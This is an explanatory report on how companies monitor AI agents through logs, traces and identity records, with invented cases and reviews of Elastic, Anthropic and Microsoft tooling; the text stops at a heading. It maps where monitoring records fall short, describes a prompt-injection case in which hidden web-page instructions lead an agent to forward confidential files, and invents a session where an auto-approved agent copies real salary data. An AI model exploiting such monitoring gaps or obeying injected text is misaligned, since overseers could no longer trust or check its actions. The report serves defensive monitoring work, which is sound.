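# Agent telemetry and contextual monitoring: what records can and cannot reveal about autonomous AI behaviour

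## What security monitoring records, and what an AI agent adds

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can call tools (search a mailbox, edit a file, query a database) and act on the results. Companies that use agents record the agents' actions as telemetry, which consists of the logs, measurements and timings that a running system produces about itself. This telemetry often lacks details an investigator needs, such as whose account the agent was using or how confidential a file was, so companies combine it with their records of identity, data access and applications. Contextual monitoring means reading these records together to explain what an agent did and why.

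Agent monitoring takes most of its methods from security teams, who were collecting and cross-checking logs long before language models existed, mainly to catch human intruders. It also takes on some of their assumptions, including that an ordinary account has a person behind it whom someone can call.

### From a log entry to an alert

A log is a series of dated entries, usually one per event, that a program writes as it works. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (2006) reproduces an entry from a web server's log from October 2005. The entry gives the address of the machine that sent a request, the time, the page requested, a status code and the size of the reply. The request contains commands meant to make the server download a file named "nikons" and run it. The username field holds only a dash because nobody had logged in,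 so the entry identifies the sender only by network address. It also doesn't show whether the file ever ran.

Log entries are more useful when they record more detail. The Australian Signals Directorate published *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* in 2024 with partner agencies from eight other countries. The guidance takes its baseline for the content of log entries from a US government memorandum. An entry should include, where applicable, an accurate timestamp (ideally to the millisecond), device and session identifiers, source and destination addresses, the user ID and the command. A unique number for each event makes it easier to match entries with one another.

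Software called a SIEM, short for security information and event management, does the matching. It collects logs from many systems, puts them in one format and raises alerts from them. Firewalls, servers, applications and door badge readers send their log entries to a central store, either directly or through a small forwarding program on each machine. Security manuals have long called this program an "agent", a use of the word that has nothing to do with AI. Coverage is rarely complete. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that forwards logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers, the machines that hold accounts and check passwords. The SIEM misses whatever happens on the other two. The directorate also warns that a failed query often returns no report, which a team can easily take to mean that there was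 nothing to report.

The next step is normalisation, which means rewriting the entries in a common form. One product labels the sender's address "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress"; one writes 2:34:56 P.M. EDT and another 14:34 with the time zone in a separate field. Clocks that disagree are a worse problem. In NIST's example, timestamps put event A 45 seconds before event B when A happened two minutes after B. Investigators may use the order of events to infer cause and effect, so the agencies recommend one trusted time source and Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) throughout.

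The SIEM can then enrich the entries with facts that the original source did not have, such as whether the target machine has a known vulnerability, how important that machine is, or whether the sender's address is on a list of addresses that attackers have used. An attack on a vulnerable or important machine gets a higher priority. This is a limited form of contextual monitoring, since the added facts come from outside the log and change how an analyst reads it.

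The SIEM then correlates entries by searching for relationships between two or more of them. The most common method is a fixed rule that matches logged values such as times, addresses and event types. When entries match, the software usually writes a new entry that combines their information, and it may raise an alert.

### Ten failures and a success

A typical rule of this kind raises an alert if one address fails to log in to one account ten or more times within five minutes and then succeeds within the next five minutes. In this invented example, the following events reach a company's SIEM one night, with times already in UTC.

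| Time | Source | Account | Sender's address | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:14:05 to 02:15:40 | Remote-access gateway | r.lindqvist | 203.0.113.40 | 6 failed log-ins |
| 02:16:10 to 02:17:50 | Mail server | r.lindqvist | 203.0.113.40 | 4 failed log-ins |
| 02:18:20 | Mail server | r.lindqvist | 203.0.113.40 | Successful log-in |

Neither source has ten failures on its own. Together they have ten within three minutes and 45 seconds, followed by a success half a minute later, so the rule produces an alert. If the mail server's clock had run three minutes fast, the same ten failures would have appeared to span six minutes and 45 seconds, and the rule would not have produced an alert.

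Enrichment adds Lindqvist's department, payroll, and the fact that the account has never logged in from this address. An analyst on the night shift queries the store for everything the account did after 02:18 and finds that it opened 340 payroll files. This looks like the work of someone who guessed her password, but it could also be Lindqvist herself, working late from abroad. Her new tablet may have kept retrying her old password until she typed the new one, and a program may have copied her folders as soon as she connected. The records fit both explanations, so the analyst needs to phone Lindqvist to find out which is right. The Australian Signals Directorate writes that security teams need the authority to ask users about their behaviour on the network.

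Most alerts turn out not to be real incidents. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, the more common mistake is to collect too much and alert too often, until analysts suffer "alert fatigue" and miss a real event or get to it late. Some organisations add software that responds automatically, for instance by revoking a credential, so a false alarm can cut off an employee who did nothing wrong. The directorate says it can take up to 18 months to discover an incident. Yet its suggested starting point for organisations new to detection is to keep administrative and security logs for at least a year and informational logs, which give other events their context, for 90 days. An organisation that kept to those minimums would lose the informational logs first, and could discover an incident only after that context was gone.

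### How SIEM acquired behavioural baselines

Before the 1990s, administrators mostly read logs by hand. TechTarget's *The history, evolution and current state of SIEM* recounts that commercial intrusion detection systems arrived early in that decade. These systems compared network traffic with rules and known attacks, but they produced many false alarms and could not combine events from several systems. Vendors also sold security information management products, generally for auditors, and security event management products, generally for incident responders. The two merged into security information and event management (SIEM), a name the research firm Gartner coined in a 2005 report. In 2006, NIST described SIEM as relatively new.

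Fixed rules can only catch what somebody thought of beforehand. An intruder who stays under the threshold or logs in with a valid password triggers no alert. TechTarget dates machine learning in SIEM products to around 2015, and user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) was part of the same move towards detecting anomalies. UEBA software builds a behavioural baseline, a statistical description of what is normal for a user or device, and scores departures from it. In Lindqvist's case, it could have flagged a first log-in from a new address at two in the morning even if the password had been right the first time.

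The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend UEBA mainly against intruders who "live off the land", which means using the legitimate tools already on a system. Their example is Volt Typhoon, a group that has targeted critical infrastructure since mid-2021, almost exclusively with such tools. An administrator might have run any one of the group's commands, but the overall pattern was unusual.

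A baseline can show only that activity is unusual. The agencies list odd hours, unfamiliar devices, large downloads and "impossible travel" (log-ins from two places too far apart for anyone to have made the journey in the time between them), but they say that any of these may be legitimate and that a person has to check. Baselines also take at least several weeks to build, and if an intruder is already inside during those weeks, the software may learn the intrusion as normal. The same cautions apply to agents, for which Microsoft also recommends baselines in a 2026 post on observability for AI systems. Agents add another difficulty because what they do next depends on text.

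### What happens in an agent run

Suppose Lindqvist asks her company's AI assistant to send the March invoice from Harbour Print to accounts. The software around the model first assembles the model context, which is all the text the model will receive. This includes the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, a description of the available tools and her request. The software then sends this text to the model, a step known as a model call.

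The model can only produce text, so it cannot open a mailbox itself. Here it produces a tool call, which is a request in a set format for outside software to search the mail for the words "Harbour Print March". The software runs the search, adds the result to the context, and calls the model again with the longer text. This loop continues until the model produces a final message to the user instead of another tool call.

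Three sorts of telemetry come out of such a run. Logs are again dated entries about single events. Metrics are numbers that the software measures over time, such as response time, error counts, or tokens used (a token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which models read and write). A trace is the linked record of one run from beginning to end, and a trace consists of spans, each of which covers one timed step. Lindqvist's request might leave this trace:

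| Span | Start | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | 0.0 s | 1.8 s | Request to search mail |
| Tool call: search mail | 1.8 s | 0.4 s | Two invoices, an original and a corrected one |
| Model call | 2.2 s | 2.1 s | Request to send the original |
| Tool call: send mail | 4.3 s | 0.3 s | Sent to accounts |
| Model call | 4.6 s | 0.9 s | Message to the user: done |

An agent can send the wrong invoice while every metric looks normal, because no step failed or ran slowly. A trace of that run would help an engineer find which part of the system to speed up. IBM's *Why observability is essential for AI agents* gives the example of a web search that takes five seconds while every other step takes milliseconds. Finding out what went wrong with the invoice requires the transcript, which is the full text of the run, including its instructions, model output, tool calls and results.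 A trace includes that text only if the operator chose to store it.

Microsoft makes the same point with a more serious example, in which an email agent asks a research agent to look something up. The research agent fetches a web page containing hidden instructions and returns the text. The email agent treats that text as trustworthy and forwards confidential documents to outsiders. This is prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in material it reads as an instruction. Again there are no errors and the health metrics stay normal. Microsoft therefore advises operators to record what went into the context at each step, where each piece came from and how far it could be trusted, along with the arguments of each tool call and the permissions in force. It adds that privacy and retention rules should govern how much of this a company keeps. This constrains record-keeping, because the transcripts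 most useful to an investigator also contain people's correspondence.

### Whose account, whose instruction

In the log-in example, the account name stood for a person, rightly or wrongly. An agent makes that link less reliable. If the assistant works through Lindqvist's own account, the mail server's log records the message under her name and may not show whether she typed it or the agent sent it with a tool call. If every assistant in the company shares one service account, the log shows that an assistant sent the message but not on whose behalf.

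The tidier arrangement gives the agent its own identity, an account in the company's directory separate from that of the person it works for. The agent then has delegated authority, which is permission to act on behalf of a named person. If the software records both names in each entry, an investigator can tell that this agent sent this message for Lindqvist.

Even then, permission is different from instruction. The assistant had permission to send mail from her mailbox. She asked it to send an invoice, and if asked which one, she would presumably have said the corrected one. Directory records can show that the assistant was allowed to send the original. Evidence of whether she wanted that would be in her words, which are in the transcript if they were recorded at all.

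### Why the same request can end differently

The correlation rule in the SIEM is deterministic: the same entries always produce the same alert, and anyone can read the rule to find out why. A language model usually runs differently. At each position in its output it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

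Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is the "temperature", a positive number that the operator or the provider sets. Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. Then the model computes new scores for the next position.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each option the model had when it picked an invoice was a single token, and that at T = 1 the corrected invoice had a probability of 0.65, the original 0.30, and asking the user a question 0.05. In a hundred runs from the same context, the agent would send the original about 30 times. At T = 0.5, the formula squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, so the original's probability falls to about 0.17. As T approaches zero, the model picks the most likely token almost every time. Runs may still differ, because small numerical differences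 between computations can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is picked, and the mailbox may have changed between runs.

The longer a run, the greater the chance that an agent departs from the most likely option at least once. If an agent makes 20 choices in a row and the most likely option has a 95 percent probability each time, only about 36 percent of runs (0.95 to the power of 20) take that option every time. A different choice early on also produces a different tool result, so later choices start from different text.

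The transcript records the sampled token, but it includes the 65 percent chance of a different one only if the provider exposes the probabilities and the operator stores them. Even stored probabilities would not show why the model scored the original as high as it did. IBM, which sells monitoring software, describes "agent decision-making logs" that contain the chosen action, the prompts and, where available, the scores. It says these logs do not imply access to hidden reasoning.

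### What happened, on whose authority, and why

An investigator can ask of any set of agent records what happened and on whose authority. Establishing what happened means identifying the actions, their order and their effects. For the invoice, the trace and the mail server's log together contain this information if both are complete and their clocks agree. Establishing authority requires the identity behind each action, the permissions that identity held, and the instruction it was following, which may be in three separate systems.

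"Why" is the hardest question to answer, partly because it can mean more than one thing. It can mean which piece of text led the agent to name the wrong invoice. The search may have listed the original first, for example, or the email with the correction may have had a vague subject line. An investigator can test such guesses by changing the text and running the agent many times, though a single rerun proves little when the agent names the original in 30 runs out of 100 anyway. "Why" can also mean what happened inside the model between reading the two invoices and naming one, which ordinary telemetry doesn't record. When the analyst wanted to know about the log-ins at two in the morning, she could phone Lindqvist and ask. She can ask the assistant about its choice too, but it will generate its fluent answer token by token, just as it generated the mistake, so the explanation may also be wrong.

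## Elastic's monitoring of coding agents

Elastic sells Elasticsearch, a database for storing and searching logs, and a security monitoring system (SIEM) that runs on it. In April 2026 its security team explained how it monitors two Anthropic agents that Elastic's engineers use. Claude Code is a coding assistant that edits files and runs commands on a developer's laptop. Claude Cowork, part of the Claude desktop app, reads files and runs code in a sandbox (a sealed-off part of the machine). It also uses services such as Slack and Google Calendar through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools.

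Niemi (2026), in *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic*, publishes most of the team's settings, so another company could copy the set-up. The post also advertises Elastic's products. It lists uses the team was still building and gives no figures for incidents found or false alarms, so it is better evidence of what the records contain than of how well the monitoring works.

### What the two agents record

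In April both products sent the same five types of event. A user_prompt event records what the user asked. An api_request event records the model's name, cost, token counts and response time for one model call, and an api_error event records a call that failed. When the model asks to use a tool, a tool_decision event records whether the call went ahead and who or what approved it. After the tool finishes, a tool_result event records its name, whether it succeeded and how long it took.

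Four fields link the events. The user.email field identifies the person's account, and session.id identifies a single conversation with the agent. All events that follow from one request share the same prompt.id. The event.sequence counter helps put events in order.

### From the laptop to the index

The events use the format of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common ways to produce and send telemetry. Elastic's IT department delivers a settings file to each laptop that turns on Claude Code's telemetry and gives the address of a collector. According to Niemi, users cannot override this file. However, Anthropic notes in its current documentation that locking the destination does not also lock which kinds of telemetry the agent sends, so administrators need to lock both.

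The collector, a program on Elastic's own servers, checks each sender's access token, reads which product the events came from and passes them to the matching store in Elasticsearch. Elasticsearch treated every value as text by default, so the team had to declare the relevant fields as numbers before anyone could add up costs or average response times. Each tool call's arguments also arrived packed into one long string. A processing step now unpacks the string so that an analyst can, for example, search for every call to a particular Slack tool.

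An empty search result may mean only that the events never reached the collector. In April, Cowork's sandbox blocked telemetry without warning unless an administrator had added the collector to a list of permitted addresses. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Cowork normally sends events from the user's device and adds the collector to the list itself when a session needs it. Other faults can still stop delivery. For example, if a company uses a script to supply the log-in details for its collector and that script breaks, the collector receives nothing from the session until someone fixes the script.

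### A session in seven events

In this invented example, a developer named Marek works at Lindqvist's company and uses Claude Code. The company has turned on recording of prompts and tool arguments. All seven events carry Marek's email address and the same session.id. Marek closed the program after the second event and resumed the session later that morning.

| No. | Time | Sequence | Prompt | Type | Main contents |
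|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:12:04 | 0 | A | user_prompt | "The payroll export test is failing. Please fix it." |
| 2 | 09:14:40 | 1 | A | api_error | Model unavailable after 11 attempts |
| 3 | 10:40:02 | 0 | B | user_prompt | "Try again" |
| 4 | 10:40:08 | 1 | B | api_request | One model call, 6.0 s, $0.06 |
| 5 | 10:40:08 | 2 | B | tool_decision | Run a command: accepted, source "config" |
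| 6 | 10:40:49 | 3 | B | tool_result | Command "refresh-test-data": success, 41 s |
| 7 | 10:40:54 | 4 | B | api_request | One model call, 4.6 s, $0.02 |

Suppose refresh-test-data copies real salaries from the live payroll database into a developer's test folder. An investigator notices event 6 and wants to know what led to it. Searching for prompt B returns events 3 to 7, but the request behind them is only "Try again". Searching for the session.id also returns events 1 and 2, which include the original request.

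The investigator then has to put the events in order. Niemi described event.sequence as a counter that keeps rising within a session. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the counter restarts at 0 whenever Claude Code starts, so a resumed session can repeat earlier numbers. Here the failed model call and the successful one, about 85 minutes apart, are both numbered 1. Anthropic advises sorting by time and using the counter only to order events with the same timestamp, such as events 4 and 5.

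In the right order, the events show that someone using Marek's account asked for a fix at 09:12, but the model was unavailable. Someone using the same account asked again at 10:40. The agent then ran refresh-test-data with no new approval from a person, and the program finished 41 seconds later.

| Event | What it establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| user_prompt (1, 3) | The text submitted under Marek's account, and when | Whether Marek typed it, since Claude Code also logs a prompt for turns it starts on its own |
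| api_error (2) | The model call failed and Claude Code stopped retrying | The time and cause of each earlier attempt |
| api_request (4, 7) | A model call took place, with its model, cost and length | The text the model received and the text it produced |
| tool_decision (5) | Claude Code allowed the command automatically | Which rule or setting allowed it |
| tool_result (6) | The command ran for 41 seconds and ended without an error | What the command read, changed or sent, and what it printed |

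### Who approved the command

The source "config" in event 5 could mean that the approval came from the project's settings, Marek's own settings, company policy or a permission he gave earlier in the session. It could also have come from the classifier in Claude Code's "auto mode", which checks calls in place of the user. If Marek chose "don't ask again" for this command last week, the log recorded his choice once, as "user_permanent". Anthropic explains that in an ordinary terminal session every later call under that rule appears as "config". The record of his decision would then be in the logs of another session, which the company may already have deleted.

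Recent versions narrow this down a little. Version 2.1.301 added a field for the classifier's verdict, so an investigator can tell which decisions the classifier made. Versions 2.1.307 to 2.1.311 could also send a separate "safety event" with a field for the source of the rule involved. Anthropic then withdrew the event, and no setting restores it in version 2.1.312 or later. To find the rule that allowed refresh-test-data, the investigator may need a copy of the settings as they were that morning.

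Marek's name is on every event because Claude Code works under the developer's own account in a session the developer starts. If a company connects with a direct API key or through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, the events contain no email address and identify only the installation and the session, unless the company adds the person's name itself. When someone starts a session by tagging Claude in a shared channel, it runs under an identity that belongs to the whole organisation, so the user fields do not identify who made the request.

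### Why the agent ran it

Niemi writes that the telemetry shows both what the agent decided to run and why, with the "why" coming from the preceding user_prompt. In Marek's session, that prompt is "Try again", and even the original request doesn't mention refreshing any data. The request is good evidence of what Marek wanted, but many different commands could have served that purpose, and it doesn't show why the model picked this one.

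The model may have found the name refresh-test-data in a code comment or in the project's instruction file, which Claude Code can add to the model context before the first call. Neither text would appear in the five event types. Niemi also proposes matching tool_result events with records from the laptop's operating system. Those records would show which files and network connections the command involved, but not why the model chose it.

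A company that wants the missing text can set Claude Code to save the complete body of each request to the model. These bodies contain the model context, so they come close to a full transcript. Claude Code truncates them at 60 KB by default when it sends them inside the event, but a company can have it write them whole to files instead. Even at this setting, Anthropic always removes the model's "extended thinking", which is its reasoning text. An investigator with every logging option enabled could search the requests for "refresh-test-data" and find where the model had seen it, but could not read the reasoning that led to the tool call.

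Claude Code also keeps a transcript of each session on the laptop, and identifiers in the events match entries in the transcript. However, the transcript's format can change with any release, and Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. The transcript could be the most detailed record, and 30 days is a short time to keep it given how late some incidents come to light.

### The defaults

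The records include this content only if the company has turned it on. Claude Code sends no telemetry to a company's collector until somebody enables it, and Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists separate settings for prompts, the agent's replies and tool details, all off by default. With telemetry on and these settings off, Marek's two prompts would appear only as lengths of 50 and 9 characters. Event 6 would show that a command ran successfully for 41 seconds, but not which command it was. An investigator could tell that the agent did something at 10:40 but would have no reason to connect it with salaries.

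Cowork's default has changed since April, when Niemi reported that it included prompts and tool details automatically. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, current versions of the desktop app leave out this content unless the company sets a policy on the device to include it. Some older versions still send it without a policy until they update. A company that relied on the April default could therefore stop receiving prompt text after an ordinary software update. While its laptops run different versions, it might receive the full text from some and only the text's length from others. The same article says that Cowork sessions started on the web or in the mobile app leave out this content regardless of the policy.

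The list of events has grown as well. Both products can now send an assistant_response event with the text of the agent's reply, which would let the investigator read what the agent told Marek it had done. Claude Code's documentation describes more than two dozen event types, and Elastic's *Claude Cowork*, the guide to a ready-made integration that replaces much of the hand-built pipeline, lists 16. One Claude Code event records "compaction", in which the software replaces a long conversation with a summary to make room in the model context. The event gives the approximate number of tokens before and after, but not the summary that the model works from afterwards.

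Because this telemetry doesn't cover all activity, Niemi recommends also collecting Anthropic's audit logs, which cover log-ins and changes to permissions. In Elastic's example, the audit log records that an administrator connected a new MCP server, and the telemetry records which of its tools an agent then used.

### What full logging collects

The switches are off by default for good reason. If Marek pastes a database password into a prompt to ask why it doesn't work, full logging copies the password into Elasticsearch. A command's arguments can include an access key, and a saved request can include whole files of customer data that the agent read. Anthropic warns that the added detail may be as sensitive as the session itself, and advises companies to enable it only if their collector is approved to hold such material. The central log may also be open to more people than the original file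 was, and may be deleted on a different date.

The log can still identify people when content is left out. Cowork's events include the paths of any folders the user connects and, in ordinary deployments, the user's email address, regardless of the content policy. A path can be revealing if a folder is named after a patient or a planned redundancy. According to Anthropic's help article, error messages from the model service sometimes repeat part of the request that caused them.

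A company can have the collector remove sensitive text before storage. To remove prompts, the filter has to cover two fields, because Claude Code now sends the prompt in both `prompt` and `prompt_text`. The second field exists because some databases misread the first and can lose it. A filter written before this change would remove only `prompt`, so the copy in `prompt_text` would still be stored.

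Filtering also removes evidence. If an agent sends an access key to an outside address, an investigator needs to know which key it was in order to cancel it. A filter that replaces every key with the word "redacted" protects the keys from people who read the log, but it also prevents the investigator from identifying the one that was sent. A company could instead keep full content only for agents that can reach sensitive systems, let few people read it and delete it sooner than the metadata. That would have been enough for Marek's session if the investigator had looked before the content was deleted.

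### OpenTelemetry's names for agent activity

Claude Code and Cowork follow OpenTelemetry's rules for sending data, which don't specify what an event should be called or which fields it should have. OpenTelemetry covers names separately, in its "semantic conventions". Its conventions for generative AI describe a run mainly as a trace made of spans. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai et al., 2026) explains that each call to an agent, model or tool becomes a span. The conventions also have spans for creating an agent, retrieving documents and running a multi-step workflow.

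Each span has attributes with agreed names. The attribute gen_ai.operation.name gives the kind of operation, gen_ai.provider.name the model's provider, and gen_ai.request.model the model. Others give the tool's name, an identifier for the tool call and the number of tokens used. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the name of a model-call span is the operation followed by the model. Event 4 in Marek's session would become a span named "chat" plus the model's name, and event 6 one named "execute_tool" plus the tool's name.

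The names are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in five successive versions, including 1.37, which replaced the attribute gen_ai.system with gen_ai.provider.name, 1.39, which added MCP, and 1.41, which split the span for calling an agent into two kinds. To avoid breaking existing systems, OpenTelemetry lets software that used version 1.36 or earlier keep the old names unless someone chooses the new ones, so two programs can both follow the conventions and still label the same fact differently.

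OpenTelemetry labels the conventions "Development", meaning they are not yet stable. It moved them into their own repository in June 2026. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the repository had no official release as of 21 August.

Claude Code mostly uses its own field names, and sometimes a name similar to one in the conventions has a different meaning. Suppose a model call involves 2,000 new input tokens, 30,000 that the service reads from a cache of earlier text and 1,000 that it writes to the cache. Claude Code reports input_tokens as 2,000, but the conventions define gen_ai.usage.input_tokens as the sum of all three, 33,000. If a company renames input_tokens to gen_ai.usage.input_tokens without adding the cached tokens, its charts will make Claude Code appear to use far fewer input tokens than an agent that counts by the conventions.

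Common names don't link the records of different agents either. Siddharth and colleagues at IBM built a system in which five agents each write a separate log of their model and tool calls. Following one request means joining the logs of all the agents that handled it. The team suggests passing a trace identifier along with each request, which would link the logs directly.

### Agent Beacon and the missing detection rules

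Most companies have more than one brand of agent. Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon* (June 2026) describes Agent Beacon, an open-source program from Asymptote Labs designed to combine records from Claude Code, Cowork, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the code editor Cursor into one log that a company can forward to its SIEM. For Claude Code and Codex, it sets up OpenTelemetry export to a collector on the same machine. For Cursor, it installs hooks, small programs that run when the agent does something and can record only the details Cursor makes available. Unlike Claude Code, Beacon records full content by default, but it has settings to remove or redact it.

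Asymptote's chief executive, Justin D'Souza, told Help Net Security that the industry still lacks a standard way to write detection rules, which specify which agent activity is suspicious. He blames the lack of a normalised schema, an agreed list of events and fields. His company offers such a schema, so he has an interest in saying this, but Elastic's own software supports his explanation. In April, a search for the MCP server an agent had used needed the field `tool_parameters_flattened.mcp_server_name`. In Elastic's later integration for Cowork, the field is `claude_cowork.events.mcp_server.name`. A rule written for the first field would find nothing in the integration's data, even though both concern the same agent and the same company's database.

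Anthropic says that Claude Code supplies only raw events and leaves baselines, correlation and alerts to the customer's SIEM, so customers need their own detection rules. With a shared schema, a security team could write one rule for all its agents, such as an alert whenever an agent runs refresh-test-data after an automatic approval. The team would still have to judge whether each alert deserved attention. Ten failed log-ins followed by a success are unusual for almost any account, but refreshing the test data might be exactly what Marek's project needed or a serious breach of the company's rules on salary data, and the rule would fire in both cases. Beacon's log would also leave a gap in the investigation, because Beacon does not monitor processes or generally trace which credentials an agent used. The team would need other records to find out whose access to the payroll database refresh-test-data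 had relied on.

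## Microsoft's joining of agent, identity and data records

To find out whose access a command relied on, an investigator needs records from the directory that holds the company's accounts and from the system that holds its data. Many companies buy both from Microsoft, along with software for building agents and a SIEM, so Microsoft is well placed to put matching identifiers in the logs of all these products. On 1 May Microsoft (2026) put Agent 365, its service for registering, monitoring and restricting agents, on general release. In November Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents with it. That figure doesn't show how many of the agents are active or monitored. Many of the service's features are still in preview, so customers can try them but Microsoft may change them.

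### Which product keeps which record

Agent 365 keeps a register of a company's agents, with details such as who owns each one and which tools it uses. Entra is Microsoft's directory of accounts, and its Agent ID feature gives an agent its own account, with named owners, a sign-in log and a risk score. Defender looks for attacks, Purview classifies data and keeps audit records, and Sentinel is Microsoft's SIEM. Scalzi (2026) writes in *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR*, a guide from the security company Compass Security, that the agent's Entra identity links several of these products.

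| Product | Main records about agents | Values that link them to other records |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 365 | Register of agents, their owners and tools | Agent ID |
| Entra | Sign-ins, permission grants, changes to accounts | Agent ID, user ID, token identifier |
| Microsoft Graph (the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 data) | Each request a program makes | Agent ID, user ID, token identifier, request identifier |
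| Purview | Audit entries from applications such as mail; prompts and responses | Agent ID, user ID, token identifier, request identifier |
| Defender | Agents' tool calls and model calls, alerts, agents' settings | Observability identifier |
| Sentinel | Copies of records from the other products | Whatever values the sources supplied |

According to the security company LevelBlue, agent activity passes through Agent 365 into a Defender table called CloudAppEvents. The table records tool calls, model calls and MCP server runs, according to Microsoft's *Configure Defender Advanced Hunting queries for agent activity*. Another table, AgentsInfo, holds the agents' settings. Van den Daele's *Hunt for AI Agent activity with Agent Info* includes a query that joins the two tables on a field named ObservabilityID. If an entry lacks that value, an analyst can still see the action, but the query won't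 connect it to the agent's settings.

AgentsInfo stores repeated snapshots of each agent. The sample query in Microsoft's documentation returns the newest snapshot, which is suitable for an inventory. An investigator usually needs the last snapshot before the incident, because someone may have added a tool or changed the access settings afterwards.

Sentinel can collect these tables. It also has a common format for agent events, which Microsoft designed to let analysts compare agents from different platforms. This is the kind of shared schema that D'Souza found was lacking, but it helps only companies that bring their agent records into Sentinel.

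Companies have to pay for much of this and switch it on. Scalzi warns that some features may need an Agent 365 add-on or Microsoft's E7 licence. Microsoft notes that Defender gets detailed records of agents' actions only after an administrator enables a connector to Microsoft 365. A separate setting lets Defender keep excerpts of prompts. Scalzi mentions Microsoft's assurance that it redacts sensitive information from these excerpts, but does not test that claim.

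### One payroll file, five records

In an invented example, Lindqvist asks an agent called Payroll Helper how much overtime the company paid in March, and the agent reads a file named payroll-march to answer her. She is allowed to open the file, and the agent is allowed to help her with it. A month later, an auditor has to account for every time the file was opened and finds five records, whose identifiers are shortened here.

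| Record | Time (UTC) | Contents | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in (Entra) | 09:29:40 | Payroll Helper received an access token on behalf of Lindqvist | Agent A17, user U4, token T58 |
| Tool call (Defender) | 09:30:12 | Payroll Helper asked to read payroll-march | Agent A17, file F9 |
| Request (Microsoft Graph) | 09:30:13 | Request for the file, with permission to read files | Agent A17, user U4, token T58, request R203 |
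| File read (the file store's own log, in Purview) | 09:30:13 | The file store delivered payroll-march | Agent A17, user U4, token T58, request R203, file F9 |
| Sensitivity label (Purview) | A week earlier | "Confidential: payroll" | File F9 |

The tool call shows what the agent asked for, but the request can fail. The file store's own log confirms that the agent received the file. If the company also recorded the prompt, the auditor can read Lindqvist's question, which is the best evidence of why anyone needed the file.

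In this example the tool call has no token or request identifier, so the auditor has to match it to the file store's entry by agent, file and time. This works when few people are using the agent. If Payroll Helper serves 40 people at the end of the month, two of them may ask about the same file in the same second, and the auditor could match Lindqvist's question to a file read made for a colleague. Microsoft recommends passing a stable conversation identifier from turn to turn, which would prevent the mix-up if the file store also recorded it.

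Before Payroll Helper could read anything, it needed an access token, a temporary pass that Entra issues and other services accept. (Access tokens are unrelated to the tokens in which models read text.) Each access token has its own identifier, so the auditor can use this one's, T58, to trace the file store's entry back to the sign-in. The sign-in record shows that the agent obtained the token on Lindqvist's behalf, and from which network address. Without T58, the auditor would have to guess which sign-in matched the entry, and an agent that works for many people may hold dozens of valid tokens at once.

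The Graph entry lists the permissions that came with the token. These set only an outer limit. As Graeber explains in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an agent acting for a person can do only what both its own permissions and that person's roles allow. The auditor therefore also has to check whether Lindqvist had access to payroll-march that morning. Her current access is poor evidence of this if anyone has changed it since.

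The sensitivity label shows how confidential the company considered the file. The auditor finds the label through the file identifier, F9, because a search by name could turn up a copy in another folder with a different label. The auditor also needs to know when the label was applied. If someone raised it from "Internal" to "Confidential" the day after the read, the current label would make an ordinary read look like a breach. The label describes the whole file, so it doesn't show whether the agent's answer included anyone's salary. Purview can capture prompts and responses, along with the types of sensitive information in them, but Microsoft notes that this requires the right policies and permissions.

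### Three real records of one email

Graeber, writing for the security company Red Canary, joined records in this way using real logs from a test he staged in May 2026. An agent identity named Agent001 sent an email on his behalf to an outside address, with a subject line that mentioned an invoice. The mail server's entry in Purview listed the agent's identifier, Graeber's account, the recipient, the subject and a network address, but the network address belonged to Microsoft.

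He used the token identifier and the request identifier to find the matching Graph entry, which contained the real address. He then used the token identifier to find the sign-in entry, which gave the agent's name and showed that it had received its token on his behalf. Both entries listed the same eight permissions, including permission to send mail, so he needed only one of them to establish the permissions.

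Matching these entries by time could have misled him. The mail and Graph entries give the token's issue time as 15:21:45, but the sign-in entry records the sign-in at 15:26:45, exactly five minutes later. The email went out at 15:27:05. The sign-in entry also has a field for when the log generated it, 15:28:55. An analyst who sorted the entries by that field would put the email before the sign-in that made it possible.

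Even earlier, about 20 minutes before the email, Entra had logged the consent that let agents of this type act for Graeber. The entry gave the display name of whoever consented as "Azure ESTS Service", a Microsoft service, so a search of display names for Graeber would have missed it, although the entry also contained Graeber's user name.

All three entries for the email list the sending program as PowerShell, a command-line tool, and Graeber says he captured the authorisation code for his test himself, so he seems to have operated the agent's identity by hand. His test is good evidence that the identifiers match, but the three entries don't indicate that a language model chose to send the email. Someone who had stolen the agent's credentials could leave similar entries. To show that an agent composed the message, an investigator would also need the prompt and the tool call.

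Graph's activity log doesn't mark which callers are agents. An agent appears as an application, or as a user if it has a user account, and Microsoft tells investigators to check the sign-in log to find out whether a caller was an agent. But Microsoft also warns that some Graph entries have no counterpart in the log of sign-ins by applications and agents. For those entries the join would fail, leaving the investigator with an identifier but no sign-in to explain it.

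Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether audit entries, which record changes such as new accounts and permissions, identify agents. According to its guide to sign-in and audit logs, a property called agentType marks entries that involve an agent. But according to its FAQ, audit logs don't distinguish agents by default, and Microsoft recommends looking up each identity in the directory. One page may be out of date, so a company should check its own entries before writing a detection rule that depends on agentType.

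### Acting for Lindqvist or as itself

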